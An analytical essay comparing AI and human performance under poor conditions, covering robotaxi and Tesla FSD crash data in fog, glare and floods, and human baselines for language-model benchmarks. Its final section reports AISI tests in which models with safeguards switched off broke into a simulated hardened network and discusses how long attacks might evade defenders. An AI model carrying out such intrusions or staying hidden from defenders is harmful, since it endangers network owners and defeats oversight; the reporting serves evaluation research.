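The dusk reversal is harder to explain, because it also appears in the 548 crashes that Abdel-Aty and Ding analysed. Only about 14 of them happened at dawn or dusk. Without matching or other adjustments, the odds ratio would be about 0.5, a tenth of the published figure. Matching on time of day should, if anything, bring the share of human crashes that happened at dusk closer to the automated share. The statistical model also adjusts for crash type, injury severity and what the car was doing, all of which poor light can affect. The supplement gives the light conditions for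 all the human crashes but not for the matched ones, so it is hard to tell whether the matching or the model's adjustments produced the change.

Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that low sun, shadows and changing light interfere with the cars' sensors. This is plausible, but they had no sensor data to test it. They also state that a direct comparison of automated and human crashes is not viable because exposure is so unbalanced. Their stated aim was to find how the two sets of crashes differ. Yet they write in their abstract that automated crashes "occur more frequently" at dawn and dusk.

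News coverage followed the abstract. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024) told journalists that automated vehicles are safer in many situations but "suffer more accidents" at dawn and dusk. The engineer who commented on the study criticized its lack of detail about individual crashes but did not mention the missing mileage. The study gives engineers a reason to test automated vehicles in low sun, but it is very weak evidence that these vehicles crash more than human drivers at dusk.

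### Crash mix and crash rate

An odds ratio of this kind compares the mix of crashes, not their rate per mile, so it can mislead even when the counts are perfect. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, two-vehicle crashes in which another driver ran into the back of the car were 40% less frequent per mile for Waymo than for people. They still made up 20% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 11% of people's, because Waymo's rates for other types of crash were even further below people's. From the shares alone, Waymo's cars might seem unusually likely to provoke such crashes.

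*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studies the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include companies that publish none. It compares 828 crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46.

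The turning result seems to conflict with Abdel-Aty and Ding, who found an odds ratio of 1.99 for turning. Jang replies that the two studies address different questions, because Abdel-Aty and Ding estimate the relative odds of a crash within matched scenarios. But every vehicle in their analysis had crashed, so they too compared mixes of crashes. A more convincing explanation is that Abdel-Aty and Ding covered different fleets and defined turning more broadly. Neither result shows whether automated cars crash more or less than people while turning.

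### Struck cars as a stand-in for miles

A method called induced exposure uses the crashes themselves to estimate the missing mileage. In a two-car rear-end crash, the driver who is hit has usually done nothing wrong. If being hit is mostly bad luck, the number of times a group of cars is hit should be proportional to how much those cars are driven. Researchers can then divide the number of times the group hit another car by the number of times it was hit. For human drivers as a whole, this ratio is about 1.

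Jang found that driverless cars were the striking car in the more serious rear-end crashes about an eighth as often as human-driven cars for the same amount of driving (ratio 0.121, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). Jang identified the striking car from the damage locations in the federal data instead of the companies' written accounts. This was wise, because a language model's reading of the accounts matched the damage in only 7 of 26 cases in which the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other car.

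*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo's Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, calls the method "likely ill-suited" for this purpose. Earlier studies had used it for single features such as automatic emergency braking, assuming that a car's own brakes don't affect how often others hit it from behind. That assumption is now in doubt, because a larger study with mileage data suggested that cars with automatic braking get hit slightly less often. An automated system controls all of the driving, so it could affect every type of crash. Jang acknowledges that if abrupt braking makes driverless cars more likely to be hit, the method overestimates their exposure and makes their ratio look too good.

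The insurance institute's data allow a rough check of induced exposure, because they include both miles and rear-end crashes. In two-car crashes, Waymo's cars hit another car from behind twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Induced exposure therefore gives a ratio of 2/13, or 0.15, between Waymo's rate of striking crashes and the human rate, while the true per-mile ratio was 0.09. The method understated Waymo's advantage because other drivers hit its cars less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. With only two striking crashes, this could be chance, but it shows that the error can go in either direction.

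Using the method for poor conditions would require a stronger assumption. Jang's ratio covers all conditions together. To estimate a ratio for rain, a researcher would compare striking and struck cars in rainy crashes only. Suppose a fleet has 2 striking and 10 struck crashes in the rain, for a ratio of 0.2. If cautious braking on slippery roads makes its cars twice as likely as human-driven cars to be hit, the true ratio is 0.4. Wet roads and poor visibility both make it harder for the driver behind to stop, so the bias could easily be larger in bad weather than in good. Induced exposure is a useful first look at overall performance when a company publishes no mileage, but it is a poor measure of performance in rain or fog.

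### Figures that companies publish

Even a company that knows its mileage can publish a misleading comparison if the two groups of cars drove in different conditions. Goodall examined Tesla's safety reports from July 2018 to March 2021 in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023). Cars using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed under human supervision, had a crash rate 43% lower than Teslas driven with only the standard safety features on.

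Most of that gap came from the roads. In a study of drivers' habits, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of manual miles. Human drivers elsewhere crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. If freeway driving has a crash rate of 1 unit, the expected rates from road type alone are

Autopilot: (0.93 × 1) + (0.07 × 2.01) = 1.07

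manual: (0.30 × 1) + (0.70 × 2.01) = 1.71

Even if Autopilot prevented no crashes, its expected crash rate would be 37% lower because of the types of road it is used on. Once Goodall adjusted for road type, the 43% advantage shrank to 10%. The adjustment is approximate because it assumes that leaving the freeway affects Autopilot's crash rate as much as human drivers', and the mileage shares for each road type come from only 28 cars. Weather could create a similar bias, since drivers can switch Autopilot off in heavy rain, and those difficult miles then count as manual driving.

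Waymo drives all its own miles and publishes far more detail. Its latest figures, announced in September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

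The results differ by crash type. According to Waymo, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it.

The insurance institute's injury crash rates were much lower than Waymo's own figures for both groups, at 0.28 per million miles for Waymo cars and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo counts any alleged injury, whether or not the crash would have been reported to the police. It also raises the human rate to allow for injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Despite these differences, the two methods give almost identical rate ratios, 0.18 and 0.19, which is good evidence for the overall result.

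Neither method compares AI and human drivers in the same weather or light. In a March 2026 post, Waymo compared its cars with human drivers "in the same driving conditions", but the adjustments on its data page are for vehicle type, road type and location. A rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles also implies only about 180 in the whole record. If 5% of them happened on wet roads, there would be nine, and the upper end of the uncertainty range would be about four times the lower end from chance alone.

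More miles will reduce that uncertainty, but the system changes as the miles accumulate. Jang (2026) points out in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that each software release can change the risk. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 1.75 per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024. Analysts can combine data from several winters to get enough crashes in the rain, but the result will partly describe software that is no longer on the road.

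### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have agreed on some rules for such comparisons in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, published in 2025. They came from universities, companies, insurers and independent institutes, and included Teoh and Kidd as well as several Waymo researchers. The checklist covers study quality, transparency and interpretation, and it prompted work on an international standard. Waymo states that the research behind its data page follows the checklist.

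Scanlon and colleagues consider two of the checklist's requirements the most important: both sides must count the same kind of crash, and their exposure must be comparable. The checklist also warns against mixing units. If police record 100 two-car collisions in a city, that is 100 crashes but 200 crashed vehicles. A company that counts each of its own cars in a crash has to compare that count with the number of crashed vehicles. Using the number of crashes instead would halve the human rate and make the company look worse than it is.

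A study can follow the checklist for its overall result and still provide no evidence about fog. A claim about fog requires exposure that is comparable within fog, but Waymo (2025) splits the mileage it releases only by place.

The company may not need to publish weather data to fix this. Scanlon and colleagues observe that analysts can account for many influences on crash rates if they know exactly when and where a fleet drove. With mileage broken down by place and hour, outside researchers could calculate the height of the sun and look up archived weather. They would still need the same information for human drivers, which could come from phones or connected cars.

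Scanlon and colleagues also recommend publishing the human benchmark before comparing the fleet with it. Publishing human crash rates for dark and wet roads in advance would make it harder for a company or a critic to report only the comparisons that suit them.

### Using the same place a week earlier

Researchers can measure the effect of one condition on human drivers without knowing anyone's mileage. Redelmeier and Raza (2017), in *Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight*, studied 11,095 crashes that sent people to Canada's largest trauma hospital over 20 years. They compared the weather at the place and hour of each crash with the weather there at the same hour one week earlier and one week later. If weather had no effect, bright sun should have been equally common at all three times.

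The sun was shining brightly during 2,487 of the crashes. It was shining at the same hour in 2,264 cases a week earlier and 2,254 cases a week later. From these counts, Redelmeier and Raza estimated that bright sunlight raised the risk of a life-threatening crash by 16% (95% confidence interval 9% to 24%).

The design compares the same road at the same hour and on the same day of the week, only one week apart, so the season changes little. Using both the week before and the week after also cancels out steady trends, such as growing traffic. Clear skies at night had no significant effect, as expected if sunlight was responsible. Rain and snow raised the risk.

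The main weakness is that weather can change how many people drive. If a sunny afternoon brings out 5% more traffic, crashes will rise even if each mile is as safe as before. Redelmeier and Raza also found the increase on weekdays and outside summer, when people make fewer optional trips, so extra traffic is unlikely to explain all of it. They suggest that bright light makes drivers feel they are moving more slowly than they are, but they had no speed data. Whatever the cause, clear weather is not a neutral baseline for human drivers, because a study that compares rain with bright sun will find a smaller effect of rain than one that compares it with cloud.

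The same method could work for an automated fleet, and would probably work better, because the company knows whether its cars were on that street a week earlier. It would give the factor by which rain, for example, multiplies the fleet's crash rate. Researchers could calculate the same factor for people and combine the two:

rate ratio in rain = rate ratio in dry weather × (fleet's rain factor / people's rain factor)

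If a fleet's crash rate were 0.2 times the human rate in dry weather, and rain tripled the fleet's rate but raised the human rate by half, the fleet's crash rate in the rain would be 0.2 × (3 / 1.5) = 0.4 times the human rate.

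## Investigations of failures and withdrawals in poor visibility and bad weather

Crash statistics rarely show why a car crashed. Investigators can sometimes find out by studying a few crashes closely, using the car's logs and video. They might find, for example, that the cameras lost sight of the car ahead in fog. But a few cases can't show how often that happens or whether people would have done better.

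### Tesla's supervised system in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

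FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

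Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. "Affected" could mean anything from a slightly earlier warning to no crash at all. Tesla had an interest in a high number, but even by its estimate, the update would apparently not have changed the other six crashes.

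The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), senators point out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends a car's data to Tesla, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from the data. Searching the logs for poor visibility could also miss crashes in which the system did not detect the fog. NHTSA's definition guards against this by including crashes where only a later review or a customer's complaint mentions poor visibility.

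In March, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. The opening document for this phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and adds six recent crashes that may be related. In it, NHTSA raises concerns about the updated detector as well as the original. In July, the agency sent Tesla 24 information requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to finish answering eight of them.

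### What nine crashes can establish

Nine crashes can't show that FSD is worse than people in fog, because nobody has published how far it drove in such conditions or how often people crash in them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) won't fill this gap, because it asks for monthly mileage since July 2024 by driving mode and car model, but not by visibility. The agency has to decide whether the cars have a safety defect, which doesn't require a comparison with people. It also looked specifically for FSD crashes in poor visibility, so the nine can't show that FSD crashes more often in fog than in clear weather.

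These failures are much better evidence about whether FSD can recognise its own limits. A system that sees the road poorly can still be fairly safe if it detects that its view is poor, because it can slow down or ask for help. A few failures are enough to show that a driver can't count on a timely warning. They also undercut sweeping statements such as "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted in reply to someone who said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

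Relying on cameras alone may make the second ability harder to achieve, because the software has to judge the quality of the images from the images themselves. A faint grey picture could show fog or an empty road under a dull sky. Radar would provide a separate check, since a strong radar echo from something the cameras can't see suggests that the cameras are at fault. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

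A degradation detector also has a threshold that trades missed detections against false alarms. Suppose a car drives for 10,000 minutes, 100 of them in conditions that blind its cameras. A detector that catches 90% of the bad minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the good ones will give 90 correct warnings and 99 false ones. Drivers may learn to ignore it, which gives the developer a reason to raise the threshold or make the warning less intrusive. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether changes that reduced needless braking also made the system miss more real hazards.

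The same letter is a good template for what developers could publish about this ability. In it, NHTSA asks for the detector's threshold and its counts of hits, misses and false alarms. It also asks how far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility, the system's recognition of it, the alert and the handover. But NHTSA leaves out conditions that the car can overcome by itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on or darkness with the headlights on, so the investigation provides little evidence about driving on a normal wet night.

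### Who made the error when a handover comes late

The crash rate of a supervised driving system measures the car and driver together. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles in fog, and its drivers correct 99% of these mistakes. Another makes one every 10,000 miles in fog, but its drivers have grown less attentive and correct only 90%. Both have one crash per 100,000 miles, although the first system makes ten times as many mistakes. To compare the machine's driving with a person's, researchers also have to count the mistakes drivers corrected.

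| What happens in fog | Driving error by the system? | Crash for car and driver? |
|---|---|---|
| System misses a stopped car, driver brakes in time | Yes | No |
| System misses a stopped car, warns too late, car crashes | Yes | Yes |
| System warns in good time, driver does nothing, car crashes | No, if the warning left enough time | Yes |
| System drives correctly, driver takes over needlessly and crashes | No | Yes |

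Whether a warning is late depends on what a competent driver could do in the time it gives. A driver who reacts and brakes like the model driver in the UN's lane-keeping regulation needs about 91 metres to stop from 100 km/h on a dry road. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, that driver needs a warning at least 3.3 seconds before the car would reach it at that speed. With two seconds' warning, the car would still hit the vehicle at about 84 km/h. With one second's warning, it would hit the vehicle before the driver started to brake. These figures are for a driver who is already watching the road, and one who has looked away would need longer.

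A handover that comes too late for such a driver should count as the system's error, because the system was in control when the danger arose. Tesla's website states in a footnote that FSD requires active supervision, and the driver can see the fog without being told. A driver who does nothing in thick fog has therefore also made an error, and a court may well divide the blame. But the system's error still counts, and a study can record both. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

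Someone deciding whether to use FSD in fog needs to compare drivers using it with people driving similar cars unaided in the same fog. Every crash with FSD in use counts against the car and driver together, whoever was at fault.

The choice of time window can also change whether a crash is attributed to the system or to the driver. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before it began. Tesla uses a five-second window, and Senator Markey's office (2026) lists this among the practices that lawmakers have asked NHTSA about. If the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, the crash counts under NHTSA's rule but not under Tesla's. A long window may count a driver's mistake against the system even when the handover was good, while a short one can leave out crashes in which the driver inherited a situation they could not escape. Publishing the time between handover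 and impact for each crash would let readers apply either rule.

### Robotaxis that stop for the weather

No one in a driverless taxi can take over the driving, so the operator has to decide in advance where and when it may drive. Waymo has narrowed these limits, called the operational design domain, several times since late 2025, mostly because of floods.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt. The system detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so a test that measured only how well the sensors detect water would have missed the problem.

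Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless systems. As an interim remedy, it stopped sending cars where and when flooding was more likely on faster roads. Despite these limits, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta a month later. According to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the company then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Waymo also suspended freeway rides across the country while it worked on software for construction zones and flooded roads.

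Waymo paused service in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025). On 18 November 2026, its cars were still on the road when the streets flooded. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. Several robotaxis caused traffic jams before the company suspended service, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Waymo acted earlier for the next storm, pausing service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of the bad weather (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

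Stopping in traffic is worse than staying in the depot, and a whole fleet may do it at once. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped mid-ride across San Francisco when a power cut put out traffic lights in December 2025. Weather didn't cause that incident, but a storm could have the same effect on cars that all run the same software. Human drivers also get stuck, but they are less likely to all make the same decision.

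Snow will be a harder test because in some cities it lasts for months. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes growing operations in Detroit, Denver and Washington, and reports tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions. The company does not say how many of those miles had nobody at the wheel. Driving that far is useful for training and finding faults, but far too little to establish a crash rate. At the human rate of about four crashes per million miles, people would have about 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. Even if the fleet had none over that distance, its true rate could be as high as 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human average.

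### Caution or a missing part of the record

Pausing service can be what a careful driver would do. Before the November pause, San Francisco officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Waymo followed that advice and deserves the same credit as people who stayed at home. Crashes per mile don't reflect either decision, because a cancelled trip adds no crashes and no miles. Crashes per planned trip would account for both, but a fleet that cancelled every trip would then have a perfect score, so the number of cancelled trips has to appear alongside the rate.

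A less favorable interpretation is that pauses remove the hardest miles from the fleet's record while many people keep driving. This probably has little effect on the overall crash rate. Suppose 1% of human miles are in severe storms, where people crash 20 times per million miles instead of 4. Their overall rate is then 4.16, and leaving out the storms lowers it by only about 4%. Pauses on this scale could not explain why Waymo's overall crash rate is about a third of the human rate. They matter much more for claims about storms, because a fleet that stays off the road in storms has no record of driving in them.

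Outsiders could start to tell the two readings apart if operators published their rules for stopping, including the levels of rain, flooding, visibility or ice that trigger a pause. Waymo's winter post mentions "clear guidelines" for when its cars will operate but does not state them. Operators should publish the rules before the season starts and date every later change, so that nobody can fit the rules to the results.

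Operators would also need to publish the area, start time and end time of every pause. Researchers could then compare the pauses with the weather and the human crash rate during the same hours. If a fleet stops mainly when officials issue warnings and human crash rates rise sharply, caution is a good explanation. If it also stops in ordinary rain or light snow, when people drive with little extra risk, the pauses more likely reflect a limit of the technology. With the fleet's mileage by place and hour, researchers could restrict the human comparison to the hours when the fleet was running. A fair test of a diagnostic AI similarly compares it with people on the cases it accepted.

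Pause dates alone are not enough to judge whether the operator stopped in time. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in an incident registry, reports that cars still got stuck that day even though Waymo had already reduced its fleet before the pause. A car that blocks a flooded street for an hour may never appear in a crash record, even if it delays an ambulance, so operators should report every car that stops in a live traffic lane, how long it stays there and whether staff have to fetch it.

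## Human baselines for language models and agents

Working conditions can get worse for language models and for the agents built on them, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. A patient may leave out a symptom or get a date wrong. A request may be unclear, a software tool may fail halfway through a job, or a question may come in an unfamiliar format. In computer security, someone may be trying to stop the agent.

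These conditions can affect people and models very differently. A doctor who receives an incomplete referral can phone the colleague who wrote it, while a model may have only the text. An unusual format may confuse a model but barely slow a person down. An active opponent, unlike fog, also responds to what the person or model does. For example, a network defender who spots an intruder can close the route the intruder was using, so an error rate measured against one defender may not hold against another.

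A fair experiment would give people and models the same tasks in clean and degraded versions, as the vision and speech experiments did. Few studies of language models do this, and researchers often measure human performance poorly even in good conditions.

### What benchmark reports leave out about people

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines, which measure how people perform on a test given to a model. It concludes that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough for reliable comparisons. Samples were often small or drawn from whoever was easy to recruit, and many reports left out who took part or what they had to work with.

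A later audit, *HumanVQA* (2026), covers 101 reports on benchmarks that ask models questions about images. Only 49 give a human baseline. Of those, one states a time limit and one states the screen resolution. Both details matter in poor conditions, because a person who glances at a blurred chart on a small screen may miss a label that is readable in the full-size file the model receives.

Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which population the baseline should represent, recruit from it, and test enough people to detect a difference of the size they care about. People and models should get the same questions, instructions and tools wherever possible. Researchers should check that participants are making an effort, report the uncertainty in both scores, and publish enough detail for others to repeat the test.

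*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, turns similar advice into specific requirements. Developers must state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline must explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and finds that they include many of the required details inconsistently and omit a few entirely.

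The standard also calls for a reason if the human score is neither an average nor the measure used for the model. The choice of human score can change the conclusion of the comparison. Suppose three experts each answer 80% of clear questions and 60% of degraded ones correctly, every answer is either right or wrong, and their errors are independent.

| Human score | Clear | Degraded | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
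| Average expert | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| Majority vote of the three | 89.6% | 64.8% | 24.8 points |
| At least one of the three is right | 99.2% | 93.6% | 5.6 points |

A model that scored 85% on clear questions and 63% on degraded ones would beat the average expert in both conditions and lose to the majority vote in both. Voting also makes people look more sensitive to degraded conditions, because it helps less when each voter is less reliable.

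Counting only a model's best attempt raises its measured success rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, a model allowed ten attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. A fair comparison would then use people who also had ten attempts.

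Good baselines for long tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Adding a degraded version of every task would double the hours. Each version would also need different specialists, because anyone who had already done the task would remember the solution.

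### When members of the public consult a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the best experiment on lay users, which tested models alone, people with a model, and people without one. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone with a medical problem, and 1,298 people in Britain had to say what conditions might be responsible and what the person should do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home.

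| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |
| People without a chatbot | about 47% | about the same as people with one |

The 47% was calculated from the published odds ratio. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, about 47% of the control group's did.

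When tested alone, the models received the complete scenario in a doctor's words, but people who described the same scenario in a chat often left out details. The chatbots also mentioned a relevant condition more often than the participants included one in their final answers. Performance therefore fell both when people described the scenario and when they decided what to take from the chat, and a test of medical knowledge doesn't measure either loss.

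Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. This is a reason for caution about Microsoft's diagnostic study, in which a language model answered the questions that doctors and the AI asked.

The trial is strong evidence that these chatbots did not help people with these tasks. It does not show that doctors would have done better under the same conditions, because no doctor had to work from the participants' chat messages. A fair comparison with professionals would have doctors answer the same people by text. The doctors would probably ask more follow-up questions, but they could not examine the patients or notice that they looked ill.

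The three models date from 2024, and current ones may be much better at asking for missing details. More than a thousand people took part, but they all worked on the same ten cases, so an unusually easy or misleading case could shift the results a lot. A repeat of the trial would need newer models and more scenarios. The participants were also not ill. A real patient knows more about the symptoms than a written scenario can include, but may be frightened or in pain.

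A chatbot's error rate alone doesn't show whether it is worse than the alternatives. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots in one test were "highly problematic". To choose between a chatbot and a search engine, a patient would need the same figure for the search engine on the same questions.

### Exam questions altered to defeat pattern matching

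A model can pick the right answer to an exam question because the question resembles ones in its training data. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. After a clinician checked the altered questions, 68 remained.

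Every model lost accuracy, though an ideal reasoner should have lost none because the medical facts had not changed. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, lost about 9 percentage points, or six questions. Llama 3.3 lost about 38 points, or 26 questions.

Doctors are imperfect reasoners too, and nobody tested them on the altered questions. "None of the other answers" is a harder option for anyone, because choosing it means ruling out every alternative instead of recognising one good answer. If doctors lost 15 points, Llama's loss would be 23 points larger than theirs, and DeepSeek-R1's would be 6 points smaller. The experiment shows that the change of format hurt the models, but without a human baseline it can't show that people would be hurt less. The model built for reasoning lost the least, so newer models of that kind may lose even less.

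Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) did compare models with doctors in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote questions in which a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer, and found that the models of the time did worse than physicians. However, they designed the questions around a suspected weakness of language models. This can matter a lot. In the vision experiments, performance dropped more sharply for the side whose failures had guided the choice of images. Questions built around common errors in human reasoning could favour the models.

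### Uncertain cases and unclear goals

McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) gave doctors and models the same uncertain cases in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*. They used script concordance tests, in which the test-taker reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then judges how much more or less likely one new fact makes that diagnosis. Some of the new facts are irrelevant. The study had 750 questions and results from more than 1,500 medical students and doctors. The best models did about as well as students but not as well as senior trainees and experienced doctors.

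This is a direct comparison under incomplete information, with a much larger human sample than most benchmarks have. However, the scoring may favour experienced doctors. An answer earns more credit if more members of an expert panel chose it, so a model that judged the new fact correctly but differently from the panel would lose marks. The study shows who scored higher under uncertainty, but it cannot show whose scores dropped more because of it, since the questions had no version with complete information.

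Research tasks can also be hard because it is unclear what a good result looks like. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, included such tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff also asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

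The philosophy result has a human comparison, so it supports a claim that people did better at that task. To interpret the evaluation result, we also need to know how often the same staff would have found designs by human researchers useful if they hadn't known who wrote them. A handful of failures by a model would mean little if people produced a useful design one time in ten, but would be a serious gap if people did so most of the time.

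### A hardened network with nobody defending it

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a December security test that measured success under different difficult conditions. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a computer with access to the network but no login details for its Windows systems, and they had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research department.

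Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. At 95% confidence, these results are compatible with true success rates as low as 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Any unfinished runs would lower GPT-6 Astra's score if AISI counted them as failures.

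The test is strong evidence that both models can break into this hardened network without human help. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models did original security research in the process, devising experiments and building or repairing their own tools. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also convincing because the older model faced the same network.

Several conditions were easier than an attacker would normally face. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. If an attack has to get through both stages,

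chance of success = chance of getting in × chance of taking control once inside

and the 12 successes mainly provide evidence about the second term. If the models could get past the outward-facing computers only half the time, the whole attack would succeed at most half the time, however good they were inside.

The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. This could matter a lot because the attacks were long, with a median run of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If defenders had a 10% chance of catching the intruder in each hour, a 15.4-hour attack would go unnoticed about 20% of the time and a 42.6-hour attack about 1% of the time. The 10% is invented, and a model that knew it had to stay hidden might behave differently. But although the two models had nearly identical scores in this test,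 the faster one could have a large advantage on a network with defenders.

Some differences from a real company made the test harder. The simulated network had no old, forgotten systems, which often give attackers a way in, and no employees to trick. Zorz also reports that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. So it is hard to say whether the models would do better or worse against a typical company.

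The main published comparison is with an older model, and it doesn't show how human attackers would do on the same network. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, but that estimate can't be used to work out how often experts would succeed. A human baseline would need professional security testers with the same starting access and goal as the models, a similar time limit, and no advance knowledge of the network. Half of the attempts by testers and models could then face an active security team that doesn't know whether the attacker is a human or a model.

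### What 46% of research tasks means

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents are speeding up the work of the company's own researchers. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

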